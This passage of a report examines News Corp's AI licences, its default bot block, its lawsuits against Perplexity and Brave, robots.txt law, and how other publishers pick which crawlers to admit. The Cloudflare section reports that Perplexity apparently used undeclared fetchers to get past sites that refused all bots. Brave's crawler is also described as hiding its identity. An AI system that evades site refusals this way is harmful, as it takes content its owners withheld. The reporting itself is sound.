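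It is unclear when each of these papers adopted the default. In BuzzStream's survey, The Sun disallowed all the training crawlers tested but only some of the bots that fetch pages for live answers. That result could come from a blocklist with gaps or from an allowlist with a few approved AI bots. It is also unclear whether News Corp told all the papers to adopt the default, since Deck attributes the May decision to Dow Jones alone.

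The group's chief executive holds the same view. In an interview with CNBC on 19 November, five days before Nieman Lab's report, Thomson divided AI companies into principled ones that want an agreement and unprincipled ones that don't. Thomson said News Corp would try to persuade the unprincipled ones to pay for its journalism, "or we'll sue you."

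## OpenAI and Meta: what News Corp is paid for access

News Corp already has two large agreements of the kind Thomson wants. It announced the first, with OpenAI, in May 2024 and the second, with Meta, in March 2026.

A licence is a contract that lets an AI company use the Journal's articles in its products without being sued for it. Being on the Journal's approved list only permits a bot to request the site's pages, and a search engine's crawler can be on the list without a licence. A licensee that wants full articles still needs Dow Jones to let its bot past the paywall or deliver the text another way.

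### What the two licences cover

AI companies use news to train models and to write live answers from articles they look up when someone asks a question. A trained model keeps what it has learned even if the publisher later withdraws access, but live answers need new articles every day.

OpenAI may use current and archived articles from News Corp's outlets to answer questions and train models, according to *News Corp’s OpenAI deal puts publisher on ‘cutting edge of digital age’* (2024), a story from the group's own New York Post. Meta may use articles for the same purposes. Its licence also includes the archives, but only for American and British titles, according to Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year* (2026). That leaves out The Australian and the group's other Australian papers. Both licences presumably exclude HarperCollins's books, since reports describe the licences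 as covering news.

| | OpenAI | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | May 2024 | March 2026 |
| Length | five years | at least three years |
| Reported value | more than $250 million in total | up to $50 million a year |
| Uses | training and live answers | training and live answers |
| Titles | News Corp's news outlets | American and British outlets only |

The values of both deals come from press reports. When Axios asked Almar Latour in February 2025 whether the Journal's figure for the OpenAI deal was right, he answered, "Read the Wall Street Journal is all I can say." The OpenAI sum reportedly includes both cash and credits for using OpenAI's technology, and neither side has disclosed the split. Meta could also pay less than the maximum, and the terms that determine the amount aren't public.

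Thomson wanted more than money from OpenAI. In March 2026 he told an investor conference that a "core ask" had been to avoid creating "a cannibalisation engine", meaning a service that uses a publisher's articles to take its readers. He wanted ChatGPT to highlight and link to News Corp's work, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *News Corp CEO Robert Thomson warns AI companies scraping without paying*. He also planned for News Corp to be a launch partner for advertising in ChatGPT. AI chat services send few visitors to websites, so the links are probably worth little so far, and the payments are the main benefit that outsiders can measure.

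### How much the licences add to revenue

OpenAI's $250 million, spread evenly over five years, is $50 million a year. Adding Meta's maximum of $50 million a year brings the total to $100 million a year. This assumes that OpenAI pays exactly $250 million, that its credits are worth their face value, and that Meta pays the maximum every year.

News Corp (2026) reported revenue of $9.03 billion for the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 2026, so the two licences would bring in about 1.1% of that. The share is larger when the comparison leaves out property listings and books, or uses profit instead of revenue:

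| News Corp in fiscal 2026 | Amount | $100 million as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue | $9,028 million | 1.1% |
| Revenue of Dow Jones and the News Media division | $4,724 million | 2.1% |
| Profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation | $1,627 million | 6.1% |

The last row is an upper limit because it counts all licence revenue as profit. That assumption is plausible, since the newsrooms have already paid to produce the articles and supplying them to another customer costs little.

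The $100 million is a yearly rate. News Corp will have earned less than that in fiscal 2026 because Meta's licence covered only about four months of the year. At the same rates, News Corp would receive roughly $17 million from Meta and $50 million from OpenAI, together 0.7% of the group's revenue.

News Corp doesn't publish its income from AI licences. It lists higher content licensing revenue among the reasons for growth at Dow Jones and in the News Media division, but gives no amount. In November 2025 Thomson described the group's results as ["bolstered by digital and AI-related revenues"]. By May 2026 he was saying that the effect of the OpenAI and Meta agreements would appear "in our accounts over the next few years", a remark collected in CEOInterviews' *Robert Thomson on AI partnerships*.

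Dow Jones's energy data business alone brought in $301 million in fiscal 2026, three times the estimate for both licences. News Corp earns useful extra income from AI licensing but doesn't depend on it.

### News Corp as a supplier to AI companies

Thomson calls News Corp "essentially an input company". He compares its journalism with the chips, data centres and energy that AI developers have to buy, and he expects AI to threaten "output companies" instead. His argument is largely that AI services need a constant supply of new reporting to answer questions about current events, because a model trained last year contains no information about this morning's news.

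News is harder to charge for than the chips and energy it has been compared to. A developer can't copy electricity, but it can answer many questions from a copy of an article or from another newspaper's account of the same event. News Corp has to stop others from taking its product before it can charge for it as a chip maker does. Thomson tries to do this with a strategy he calls "woo and sue". He would rather sign partners, but he threatens companies that copy without paying. At the March conference he offered "a discount for those who hand themselves in" and a penalty for those who resist.

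Latour told Axios that the choice between a lawsuit and a partnership depends on "a recognition of value", including payment for articles that an AI company may already have used without permission. Part of a new licensee's payment may therefore cover past use.

Thomson has been predicting more deals for some time:

- **November 2025.** News Corp expected to announce further AI partnerships, according to PPC Land.
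- **March 2026.** Thomson said that negotiations were at "an advanced stage" and that investors wouldn't have long to wait. The Meta licence became public within days.
- **May 2026.** In the month that Dow Jones changed its robots.txt files, he said News Corp was negotiating with other companies that "recognize the preciousness of our provenance", as quoted in TheWrap's *News Corp. Negotiating More AI Deals as It Touts Content Value*.
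- **August 2026.** He named OpenAI and Meta as existing partners and reported "advanced discussions with several other companies".

The November statements add little to this. According to Walen (2026), in *News Corp Reports Record Revenue, 42% Free Cash Flow Jump*, Chair Lachlan Murdoch told shareholders that News Corp intended to work with businesses that respect its content, and Thomson repeated the "woo and sue" line. Thomson made the same offer and threat in a CNBC interview later that month, when he divided AI companies into principled and unprincipled ones. Walen's account of the meeting mentions no new licensee.

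The quarterly results released that month show that News Corp is under no pressure to settle cheaply. Revenue rose 6% to $2.28 billion and profit, as measured in the table, rose 19%, according to Editor and Publisher's *News Corp revenue rises, with growth across most segments*. The Journal's digital-only subscriptions grew from 4.46 million to 4.66 million in one quarter.

### Whether a default disallow raises the price

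Blocking bots by default can help News Corp sell licences, because an AI company that gets the articles free has little reason to pay for them. The default also protects the companies that already pay. AI licences tend to be non-exclusive, as Briefly's *News Corp explores multi-LLM licensing playbook* notes, so News Corp can sell the same archive several times. But OpenAI and Meta would have made a poor bargain if their competitors could use the same articles for free.

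How much a publisher can charge depends on the buyer's alternatives. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of the Journal is worth $20 million to an AI developer. The developer could instead buy scraped copies for $1 million, and it expects the legal risk of doing so to cost another $4 million, so it has no financial reason to pay News Corp more than $5 million. If a clearer refusal in robots.txt strengthened News Corp's legal position and raised the expected legal cost to $9 million, that limit would rise to $10 million. For any licence, the default can raise the price only if it makes the buyer's alternatives more expensive or less useful.

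Dow Jones's default block puts the most pressure on companies whose bots obey robots.txt. If their bots aren't on the list of those allowed, these companies lose direct access to the open pages and have to negotiate or do without. The effect should be greater for live answers than for training, because a developer that copied the Journal's archive years ago still has that material but needs continued access to get new articles.

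The argument's weakness is that a company may still get the articles through someone else. In May, Thomson said News Corp was tracking "dodgy digital firms" that scrape its articles and resell them, according to CEOInterviews' *Robert Thomson on intellectual property protection*. Archives are another possible route. The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. have blocked the Internet Archive for fear that AI companies would scrape its copies, as Bode, Masnick and Moody recount in *bots*. Other newsrooms also repeat the facts in a Journal scoop, often within minutes, and copyright doesn't protect facts.

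News Corp has responded by threatening the resellers' customers. Thomson said in May that companies which knowingly buy scraped articles are "also culpable", and in August he warned that they were "patently in possession of stolen goods". Courts would have to decide such claims under copyright law, where the comparison with stolen goods is mostly rhetoric. The threat still makes sense as a bargaining move, because a reseller's bot may ignore robots.txt or pose as a browser, but the reseller's customers include companies with reputations and money to lose. If they come to expect lawsuits, scraped copies will no longer be cheap once they factor in the legal risk.

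Both licences predate the default, so they are not evidence that it raised the price. OpenAI signed two years before the May change and Meta two months before, when the Journal still used a blocklist. Meta's maximum is close to OpenAI's yearly average even though Meta gets fewer titles, but the comparison is too rough to show that prices had risen before the change, because OpenAI's deal includes credits and Meta may pay less than its maximum.

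Better evidence would be a licence between News Corp and a company whose bots the new list excludes, on terms that outsiders can compare with the earlier ones. Renewals will be another test. If the terms began when the companies announced them, OpenAI's licence expires around May 2029 and Meta's minimum term ends about two months earlier. On current evidence, the default probably helps somewhat with companies that follow robots.txt and worry about lawsuits, and has very little effect on the price that other companies would pay.

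### Publishers with less bargaining power

Few publishers can copy News Corp's approach. A regional newspaper can disallow every bot in an afternoon, but an AI company may not notice that the newspaper's articles are missing, and the newspaper can't credibly threaten an expensive lawsuit. It could instead sell access through an intermediary or agree on terms with other publishers.

Dow Jones runs an intermediary of this kind through its Factiva database. Factiva began discussing AI rights with publishers in 2023, and in November 2024 it launched a search feature that writes short summaries from their articles. It had been paying many publishers for 25 years and added the AI rights to existing contracts where it could, according to Nieman Lab's *Dow Jones negotiates AI usage agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers* (2024). The Associated Press and The Washington Post signed, as did Dow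 Jones's own titles.

When a customer's search produces a summary, Factiva links to the articles behind it and pays their publishers. The summaries use only work from publishers that have signed an AI agreement. A small publisher therefore earns money when customers use its reporting, without negotiating a sum like OpenAI's in advance. It also carries more of the risk, because it earns nothing from the feature for articles that never appear in a summary.

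AI has made it harder to decide what counts as use. Factiva usually pays a royalty when a customer opens an article, but an AI summary may draw one fact from an article that nobody opens. Traci Mabrey, Factiva's general manager, said the company needed to bring "royalty moments to chunks of data" and was developing ways to measure this.

Factiva can enforce its rules because it controls both the database and the tool that writes the summaries, so it doesn't have to rely on outside bots to stay away from publishers that haven't signed. A publisher on the open web has no such control, so Factiva's success in signing thousands of publishers doesn't show that the same arrangement would work with AI developers. When Latour spoke to Axios in February 2025, the marketplace did not yet license other publishers' work to AI companies, though he said of such deals, "That's coming." If it starts to,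 smaller publishers could gain from Dow Jones's size, but they would depend on a company that also sells its own journalism to the same buyers.

The SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) coalition is working on shared licensing standards. Its board includes the Financial Times, the BBC, Sky News, the Associated Press, Mediahuis and the owners of The Guardian and The Telegraph. Owen (2026) reports in *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* that the Daily Mail's owner joined in November 2026 and that the coalition has been nicknamed the "NATO of news".

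Common terms could save a small publisher the cost of drafting its own licence and save an AI company from negotiating thousands of them. They could also make it harder for a developer to play one publisher off against another. But the board members are large organisations, several of which can already negotiate for themselves. A local paper would gain real bargaining power only if the larger publishers refused deals that excluded it, which would mean giving up money.

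## Perplexity and Brave: lawsuits over access without a licence

Dow Jones was in court over AI companies' use of its articles well before it closed its sites to unlisted bots. It and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024, and the case is ongoing. News Corp's dispute with Brave, a browser and search engine company that sells search results to AI developers, ended in December 2026 without a ruling on whether Brave had broken the law. Neither Perplexity nor Brave had a licence like OpenAI's or Meta's when its dispute began.

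### The case against Perplexity

Perplexity's "answer engine" replies to questions in prose and cites its sources. The publishers say the company keeps an index of copied web pages, picks out those relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

In *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Failla (2025) sorted the publishers' allegations into three groups. The publishers say Perplexity infringed their copyright, first by copying a huge number of articles into its index, and second by reproducing articles in whole or in part in its answers. In their example, a paying user asked for the full text of a New York Post article and got it word for word. Third, they say Perplexity misused their trademarks by inventing text and attributing it to the Journal and the Post.

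Only the claim about the index concerns what a bot does when it visits a website; the other two depend on what users see. If the index claim succeeds, Perplexity could be liable for copying the pages even if every answer were a careful paraphrase.

Perplexity replied in a blog post within days of the filing. It accused the publishers of wanting corporations to own publicly reported facts, and pointed to its programme for sharing revenue with publishers. In court, it first asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that New York was the wrong place to hear it, or else to move it to northern California, where Perplexity has its headquarters. It also wanted ten of the articles removed from the case.

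Failla refused all of these requests on 21 August 2025. Perplexity was registered to do business in New York, rented an office and employed its chief strategy officer there, and advertised to New Yorkers, so the publishers could sue it in the state. At that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so Failla did not decide who is right about the copying.

The later rulings have also been procedural. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, reports that Failla declined to treat suits against Perplexity by The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune as related to this one. Those suits went to two other judges, so three judges in the same court could reach different conclusions about the same product. *Publishers Can't Get Performance Docs From Perplexity* (Weld, 2026) reports that on 20 March 2026 Failla denied the publishers' request for documents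 on how Perplexity measures and improves its product's performance. Failla also extended the deadlines for evidence to 20 July 2026 for factual evidence and 19 October 2026 for expert evidence. If that schedule held, the parties have finished gathering evidence, and the next big step is usually a request for judgment without a trial. As of early December there was no sign of a ruling on whether the copying was legal.

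In a separate suit by CNN, Perplexity says it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. This suggests it will make the same argument here. Under that argument, the user is responsible for an answer that copies an article. The argument is weaker against the claim about the index, because Perplexity decides what to put there.

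### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The publishers' copyright claims don't depend on whether Perplexity ignored robots.txt. Cloudflare, whose network delivers a large share of websites, tested whether Perplexity was ignoring it in the summer of 2025. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity was still reaching their pages after they had disallowed its bots and blocked them at the server.

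Cloudflare described the test that August in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. It bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that were hard to discover. It gave them a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots. This is Dow Jones's default rule without its list of exceptions. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity questions about the sites.

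Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, further requests came from a bot that didn't identify itself as Perplexity's. It estimated this undeclared traffic at three to six million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared bot too, Perplexity drew on other websites and its answers became less specific. In the same kind of test, ChatGPT requested robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed it. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

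A Perplexity spokesperson called Cloudflare's report a sales pitch and said that its screenshots showed no access to any content. In a longer reply, the company argued that its software is a user's agent and not a crawler, because it opens a page when a user has asked about it. It also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs automated browsers for many customers. Perplexity put its own use of BrowserBase at fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

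If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's estimate of the daily traffic is far too high. But the objection doesn't explain the detailed answers about the test sites. The sites' content was not available elsewhere, so those answers had to come from visits to sites that had refused all bots. It makes little difference to the publisher whether Perplexity or a contractor made the visits.

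The argument about users is more relevant, because Cloudflare tested Perplexity by asking it questions. The test therefore shows how Perplexity responded to users' requests and can't establish that it crawled disallowed sites to build its index. OpenAI has since claimed the same exemption for ChatGPT-User, so the contrast with ChatGPT is probably out of date. The remaining difference is that Cloudflare found Perplexity using a fetcher that didn't give its name, and a website can't refuse a fetcher it can't recognise. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and had an interest in the result, but its test was simple enough for others to repeat.

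### Brave and the resale of search results

On 27 February 2025 News Corp sent Brave a letter demanding that it stop using the group's articles, and Brave sued News Corp 13 days later. Brave Software's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (2025) asked a federal court in San Francisco to declare that Brave had not infringed copyright or broken a contract, and that News Corp was misusing its copyrights. The parties dropped the case in June 2025 to negotiate. The talks failed after nearly a year, and Brave sued again on 19 May 2026, the same month that Dow Jones changed its robots.txt files.

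Dow Jones and the New York Post responded on 21 July with counterclaims for copyright infringement. News Corp's *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) accepts ordinary search engines, which it describes as showing around 50 words of a page beside a link. The dispute was about a paid service Brave launched in May 2023 that lets other companies' software query its search index. A more expensive version called "Data for AI" returned longer excerpts. News Corp said these were roughly 150 to 260 words each, with up to five per search result.

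At the top of that range, one search result could contain 1,300 words, which is longer than many news articles. News Corp's examples are shorter, with about 215 words from a New York Post article, 140 from Barron's and 120 from the Journal. News Corp also says the service once returned an entire Post article with minimal changes. The Post is mostly free to read while the Journal has a paywall, which may explain some of the difference between the two papers.

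Brave charged as little as $5 per thousand queries. It also sold premium customers the right to store the results and train AI models on them. According to News Corp, Brave's customers before February 2025 included Perplexity and two other AI developers, Cohere and Mistral. If so, the Journal's text could have reached Perplexity through Brave even if the Journal had disallowed every bot Perplexity ran.

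Publishers have difficulty refusing Brave because its crawler doesn't identify itself. News Corp called this masking, and said it left publishers unable to detect the crawler or reliably block it. Brave says on a help page for website owners that many sites admit only Google, so they would shut out a small search engine that identified itself. This is a real problem for new search engines, and an allowlist makes it worse. Brave also says that it doesn't crawl pages that Googlebot may not crawl, but this means a site can't refuse Brave in robots.txt without also refusing Google. The Journal admits Googlebot, so under this rule its new default would make no difference to Brave.

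Brave argued that indexing websites, "which all search engine operators must do to exist," is fair use (Claims Journal, 2025). It described itself as the smallest of three American companies with an independent search engine of any scale, after Google and Microsoft, and accused News Corp of threatening progress in generative AI. Its head of search, Josep Pujol, had told a journalist in 2023 that Brave was selling rights to its service's output, not to the articles. That distinction is hard to maintain when the output consists of several paragraphs from an article.

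In the countersuit, News Corp sought an injunction and damages of up to $150,000 per infringement, Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters. Most of News Corp's evidence concerned the period before March 2025, when Brave apparently stopped crawling its sites and removed them from search results. News Corp saw this as an attempt to limit the damages, and said Brave might still be copying its articles from other websites.

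On 2 December 2026 the two sides told the court that they were dropping all claims and counterclaims with prejudice, so neither can bring them again. They didn't disclose the terms (Katz, 2026, *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*). Companies rarely give up claims permanently for nothing, so there was very likely a settlement. It may include a licence, a single payment for past use, or a promise by Brave not to use the articles. The Journal's return to Brave's search results would be a clue to the terms.

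The New York Times, the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel are still suing Brave, according to *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026). They too accuse it of selling scraped articles to AI companies, and they also say it bypassed their paywalls. Their cases could lead to a ruling on resale, which the News Corp dispute did not.

### Ignoring robots.txt under American law

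A publisher can try to sue a bot's operator for ignoring robots.txt, as Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and PCMag, did with OpenAI. Ziff Davis claimed that GPTBot had copied its articles even though its sites' robots.txt files disallowed the bot, and that this violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The act forbids circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

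Stein (2025), the New York judge hearing *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025 for two reasons. One was that a robots.txt file doesn't control access to a page. Under the act, a measure controls access if a visitor needs to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to get in. A password meets that test, but a robots.txt file doesn't, because a crawler can open the page just by ignoring the request. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn.

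The other reason was that OpenAI had not circumvented anything. Circumvention requires an act that disables or gets around the measure, such as decrypting a file or breaking into a computer system. Ignoring an instruction is not enough, so Ziff Davis would have lost even if robots.txt had counted as an access control.

Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations about OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt, industry practice and changes to GPTBot. Stein refused a few days later because the new allegations still described a request. This seems like the right reading of the act, since a custom doesn't control access just because most companies follow it.

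Ziff Davis had cited a 2007 Pennsylvania decision that treated robots.txt as an access control. Stein distinguished that case because the Wayback Machine's software stopped users from viewing archived pages when a site's robots.txt file excluded them. His reasoning suggests that barriers a server enforces are more likely to count as access controls under the act. A login is the clearest example, and the four newspapers' allegation that Brave bypassed paywalls is closer to what the act forbids than Ziff Davis's allegation was. A server-level block based on a bot's name is harder to classify, and Stein did not have to consider one.

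The decision also doesn't bind other courts. The law professor Eric Goldman comments in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on his blog, that it leaves the most important questions about robots.txt unanswered because it deals only with circumvention. One is whether a site's terms of service can make its refusal of bots binding as a contract. Brave had asked for a ruling that it hadn't breached News Corp's terms, but the case ended before the court ruled.

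Ziff Davis also kept its main claims, that OpenAI infringed its copyright by training on its articles and by reproducing them in answers. A publisher can bring such claims with or without a robots.txt file, but the file can help. An AI company might argue that a publisher which left its site open had silently agreed to the copying. Google won a case in 2006 partly on that basis, when a Nevada court found that an author who knew how to keep his pages out of Google's cache, but didn't, had given an implied licence. A default disallow makes this defence very difficult for companies whose bots are not on the list. It could also help show that infringement was wilful, which raises the maximum damages under American law from $30,000 to $150,000 for each work.

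Suing a supplier of scraped text may be another option. In July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss Reddit's suit against SerpApi, which Reddit accuses of scraping its content for sale to Perplexity, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Like the ruling in Dow Jones's case against Perplexity, this one only allows the suit to continue.

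### Fair use

All of these infringement claims may fail if the copying was fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying depending on such factors as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Courts have so far ruled both ways. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books to train their models, although one of them wrote that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. In 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a defunct legal research startup, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court took care to say this wasn't a generative AI case. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that in September the Justice Department supported the two companies against The New York Times and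 other publishers, telling the court that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. The publishers, who say that 10.8 million works are at stake, were still waiting for a decision in November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Even a win for OpenAI on training might not protect Perplexity or Brave, which are accused of delivering current articles to people who would otherwise have to visit the publisher or pay it. News Corp argued against Brave that its licences with OpenAI and Meta prove that a market for this use exists and that unlicensed copying harms it. The two California judges rejected a similar argument about training as circular, since a publisher loses licence fees only if the law entitled it to charge them, but the argument is stronger when the copy can replace the article.

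### The European opt-out

A machine-readable refusal has a more direct legal effect in the European Union. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including commercial companies, copy it for text and data mining, which means analysing text or data automatically to generate information. This permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. A company that copies a reserved article for mining therefore needs a licence or another exception. Article 3 gives research organisations a separate exception that publishers can't opt out of.

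The EU's AI Act builds on this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act commit to following robots.txt when they crawl the web.

Courts have disagreed about what counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that had used one of his pictures in building a dataset for training AI models. The agency that displayed the picture had forbidden automated programs in a sentence of its terms of use. In 2024 the regional court in Hamburg suggested that ordinary language might be enough, since AI systems can understand it. On 10 December 2025 the higher regional court took a stricter view, holding that software has to be able to detect a reservation of rights and act on it automatically. It found that Kneschke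 had not shown that software could do this with such a sentence in 2021, when LAION made its copy. The test therefore depends partly on the technology of the time. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so its ruling may not be final.

Robots.txt passes that test much more easily than a sentence in the terms of use, because crawlers have read and applied such files automatically since the 1990s. But the file also has to cover the particular bot. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court heard a case that DPG Media and other Dutch publishers had brought against HowardsHome, a news monitoring company. The publishers had disallowed certain AI bots by name, including GPTBot, but not HowardsHome's bot, so the court found that they hadn't shown a valid reservation against the company.

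A blanket disallow would probably count as a reservation for every bot it covers, because it is machine-readable and closes the gap that made the Dutch publishers' argument fail. This is perhaps the strongest legal reason to prefer an allowlist to a blocklist.

An operator could argue that a general "Disallow" doesn't expressly reserve text and data mining, because robots.txt controls which pages a bot may request and has no standard way to state what the operator may do with them. That argument looks weak, since a bot can't mine a page without opening it, but a publisher can guard against it by adding an explicit reservation to its terms and page code. The disallow also reserves nothing against the bots on the approved list. If Dow Jones admits a search engine's crawler without further conditions, the operator could claim that Article 4 lets it mine the pages as well. Dow Jones needs a separate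 reservation or a contract for those bots.

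## Reuters, Time and The Atlantic: choosing which bots to admit

A publisher that disallows bots by default has to decide which ones to admit. Dow Jones hasn't explained how it chose the bots on the Journal's list, but the news agency Reuters and the American magazines Time and The Atlantic have described their methods. Reuters and Time changed their default in May 2026, the same month as Dow Jones, while The Atlantic had adopted a similar policy in late 2025. Most of what outsiders know about these lists comes from the publishers' own executives.

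### Reuters: four kinds of value

Josh London, the head of Reuters Professional, said that access to Reuters's content "must be earned", according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. A bot can earn it by offering any of four kinds of value:

| Kind of value | What Reuters gains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | payment for its content | AI companies with a licence, such as Microsoft and Meta |
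| Traffic | readers who may subscribe or see advertisements | search engine crawlers |
| Site function | a website that works properly | automated systems that keep a site running, which Time also admits |
| Monetisation | advertising income | bots from the platforms that buy and sell advertising space |

Publishers can easily forget monetisation bots, such as the crawlers mentioned in AdExchanger's *How much are bots costing you* that read ads.txt, a public file in which a publisher names the companies allowed to sell its advertising space. Buyers use the file to check that the space on offer is genuine, so a site that blocks these crawlers may find it harder to sell advertisements.

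Reuters monitored bots for two years before it changed the default. Alphonse Hardel, who leads its content licensing business, said the monitoring gave it enough data to identify the bots it could block without losing revenue. Its robots.txt file admits some bots from Amazon, Google, Bing, Yahoo and OpenAI. It disallows other bots from most of the site, according to Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*.

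Neither account of the file mentions Meta's bots, although Meta has a licence. As with the Journal, Meta may get the articles another way.

The default also keeps out at least one bot that does no obvious harm. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, runs a crawler that checks whether photographs on news sites still carry embedded details such as the photographer's name. IPTC's *Reuters Top News* lists no sampled articles because the site's robots.txt disallows the crawler. Reuters sells photographs and presumably wants those details to survive, so it might have reason to admit the crawler.

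London said the change had not reduced traffic to the site so far. Hardel said that blocking "hundreds" of bots had lowered the cost of serving it. Both accounts come from the company, without figures, and Digiday published them in June, within weeks of the change. Stable traffic is also to be expected at first, since Reuters kept the search engines and removed bots it judged from its data that it could do without.

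The saving looks modest. Hardel said it could almost cover the cost of a bot-blocking vendor, which suggests Reuters roughly breaks even after paying the vendor. Reuters also blocks bots at the server, so its experience doesn't show how much a publisher would save with robots.txt alone.

Hardel supports the default mainly because it prompts AI companies to talk to Reuters about access. He said such friction had helped bring companies into negotiations before, though that was under the old default. Phil Andraos, who runs Reuters's digital business, added that a public list of approved bots helps Reuters spot unauthorised scraping, since any unlisted bot that opens a disallowed page has ignored the publisher's rules.

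### Time: bots as an audience

Time admits about 70 bots, according to its chief operating officer, Mark Howard. They include the crawlers of large AI developers and social platforms as well as the systems that run Time's own site.

Time converts its pages to Markdown, a simple text format, and sends approved bots only the article and basic information about it. An ordinary web page also contains a lot of code for layout and navigation, which an AI system has to process to get to the article. Human visitors still get the full page.

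TollBit, which sells this service, says the conversion reduces the number of tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, by 90% on average. It also says an AI system can fetch a converted page in a quarter of a second, whereas scraping and processing a large ordinary page can take over a minute. Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web* includes no independent test of either claim.

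Time has licensing deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon. According to Langer, its chief executive, Jessica Sibley, said in 2025 that they were "not financially game-changing". Howard expects the simplified pages to make Time more visible in AI answers. Time can then sell its knowledge of how those answers work.

Time launched a consulting product for advertisers in March 2026. Mobian, an advertising technology company, analyses an advertiser's campaigns to identify what the brand is trying to convey, then puts up to 100 questions about the brand to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Time scores how closely the answers match the intended message. Where they differ, Time offers to make sponsored articles and videos that might change the answers, and tracks how often AI systems cite them. Time told one large car company that YouTube channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers were influencing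 the answers more than the company's own website.

In its sales pitch, Time says AI answers cite it 30 to 50 million times a month. This self-reported figure doesn't establish that a sponsored article on its site will change what an AI system writes about a brand. Mobian's co-founder, Jonah Goodhart, said it was "way too early to know" whether the product worked, according to Digiday's *Time pitches GEO insights into a new brand offering*.

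Time began selling advertisements on the Markdown versions of its pages about a month after it started converting them. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were among the first buyers. The advertisements are questions and answers about the brand, labeled "sponsored content". Howard said that Time gets more visits from bots than from people on most days, so it has plenty of this advertising space to sell.

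AI companies could ignore such advertisements or penalise pages that carry them. In Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, Rob Derow of Boston Consulting Group compares the risk to that of cloaking, which is showing search engines different content from what people see. The advertisements are labelled for the AI system, but the answer it gives a reader may omit the label.

The publishing consultant Scott Messer argues that serving pages to bots is pure cost if it brings no clicks, advertising income or payment. Time is trying to earn that income through consulting and advertisements, but it has not disclosed prices for either. Until it reports some revenue, its policy is best seen as an experiment. Time risks little by trying it, because it has little behind a paywall and opened its 100-year archive to non-subscribers in 2023, whereas the Journal, if it admitted bots, would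 be giving away articles that millions of people pay for.

### The Atlantic: a licence or readers

The Atlantic admits an AI crawler if its operator has a licence, as OpenAI does, or if it brings in significant traffic or new subscribers. The magazine began assessing the other crawlers in the summer of 2025 with a Cloudflare tool that showed which ones were visiting its site. The Atlantic's chief executive, Nick Thompson, and chief product officer, Gitesh Gohel, listed the crawlers in a spreadsheet with the readers and subscribers that each AI service sent. They meet every week to review the results.

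One crawler that The Atlantic blocked tried to revisit the site 564,000 times in seven days, nearly once a second. Thompson did not name its operator.

The Atlantic has no fixed threshold for traffic. Thompson told Digiday, in *Inside The Atlantic's AI bot blocking strategy*, that it would "definitely" block a company that sent one subscriber, but that 1,000 would be different. At $80 each, 1,000 subscribers would bring in $80,000 a year, but they would add only about 0.1% to The Atlantic's base of more than a million. Thompson said that most AI platforms drive almost no traffic.

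Thompson weighs this income against helping to build a competing product and losing leverage in negotiations and lawsuits. He did not put a monetary value on either, so the decision depends mostly on judgement, even though the weekly figures make it look like a calculation. Several AI companies contacted Thompson after he publicised the policy, but the discussions led to no deals.

The test works best for services that already have many users. A new AI search engine can't send many readers at first, and if The Atlantic blocks its crawler, the engine may never index enough of the magazine's articles to send more. A publisher could avoid this by admitting new search crawlers for a trial period and then checking the results.

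PPC Land's *IAB Australia forces every crawler into one of four verdicts* describes a simpler approach from the trade body IAB Australia, which advises publishers to decide by type of bot. They should admit search crawlers, and block training crawlers or charge them for a licence. AI agents acting for a user get conditional access, with restrictions on pages funded by advertising. Publishers should admit bots that keep a site running once they have verified the bots' identity, and block unknown bots unless they can prove they are legitimate. A small publisher could follow these rules without two years of data, but could not use them to judge whether a particular AI search crawler sends enough readers to justify access.

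### Selling content, gaining visibility or cutting costs

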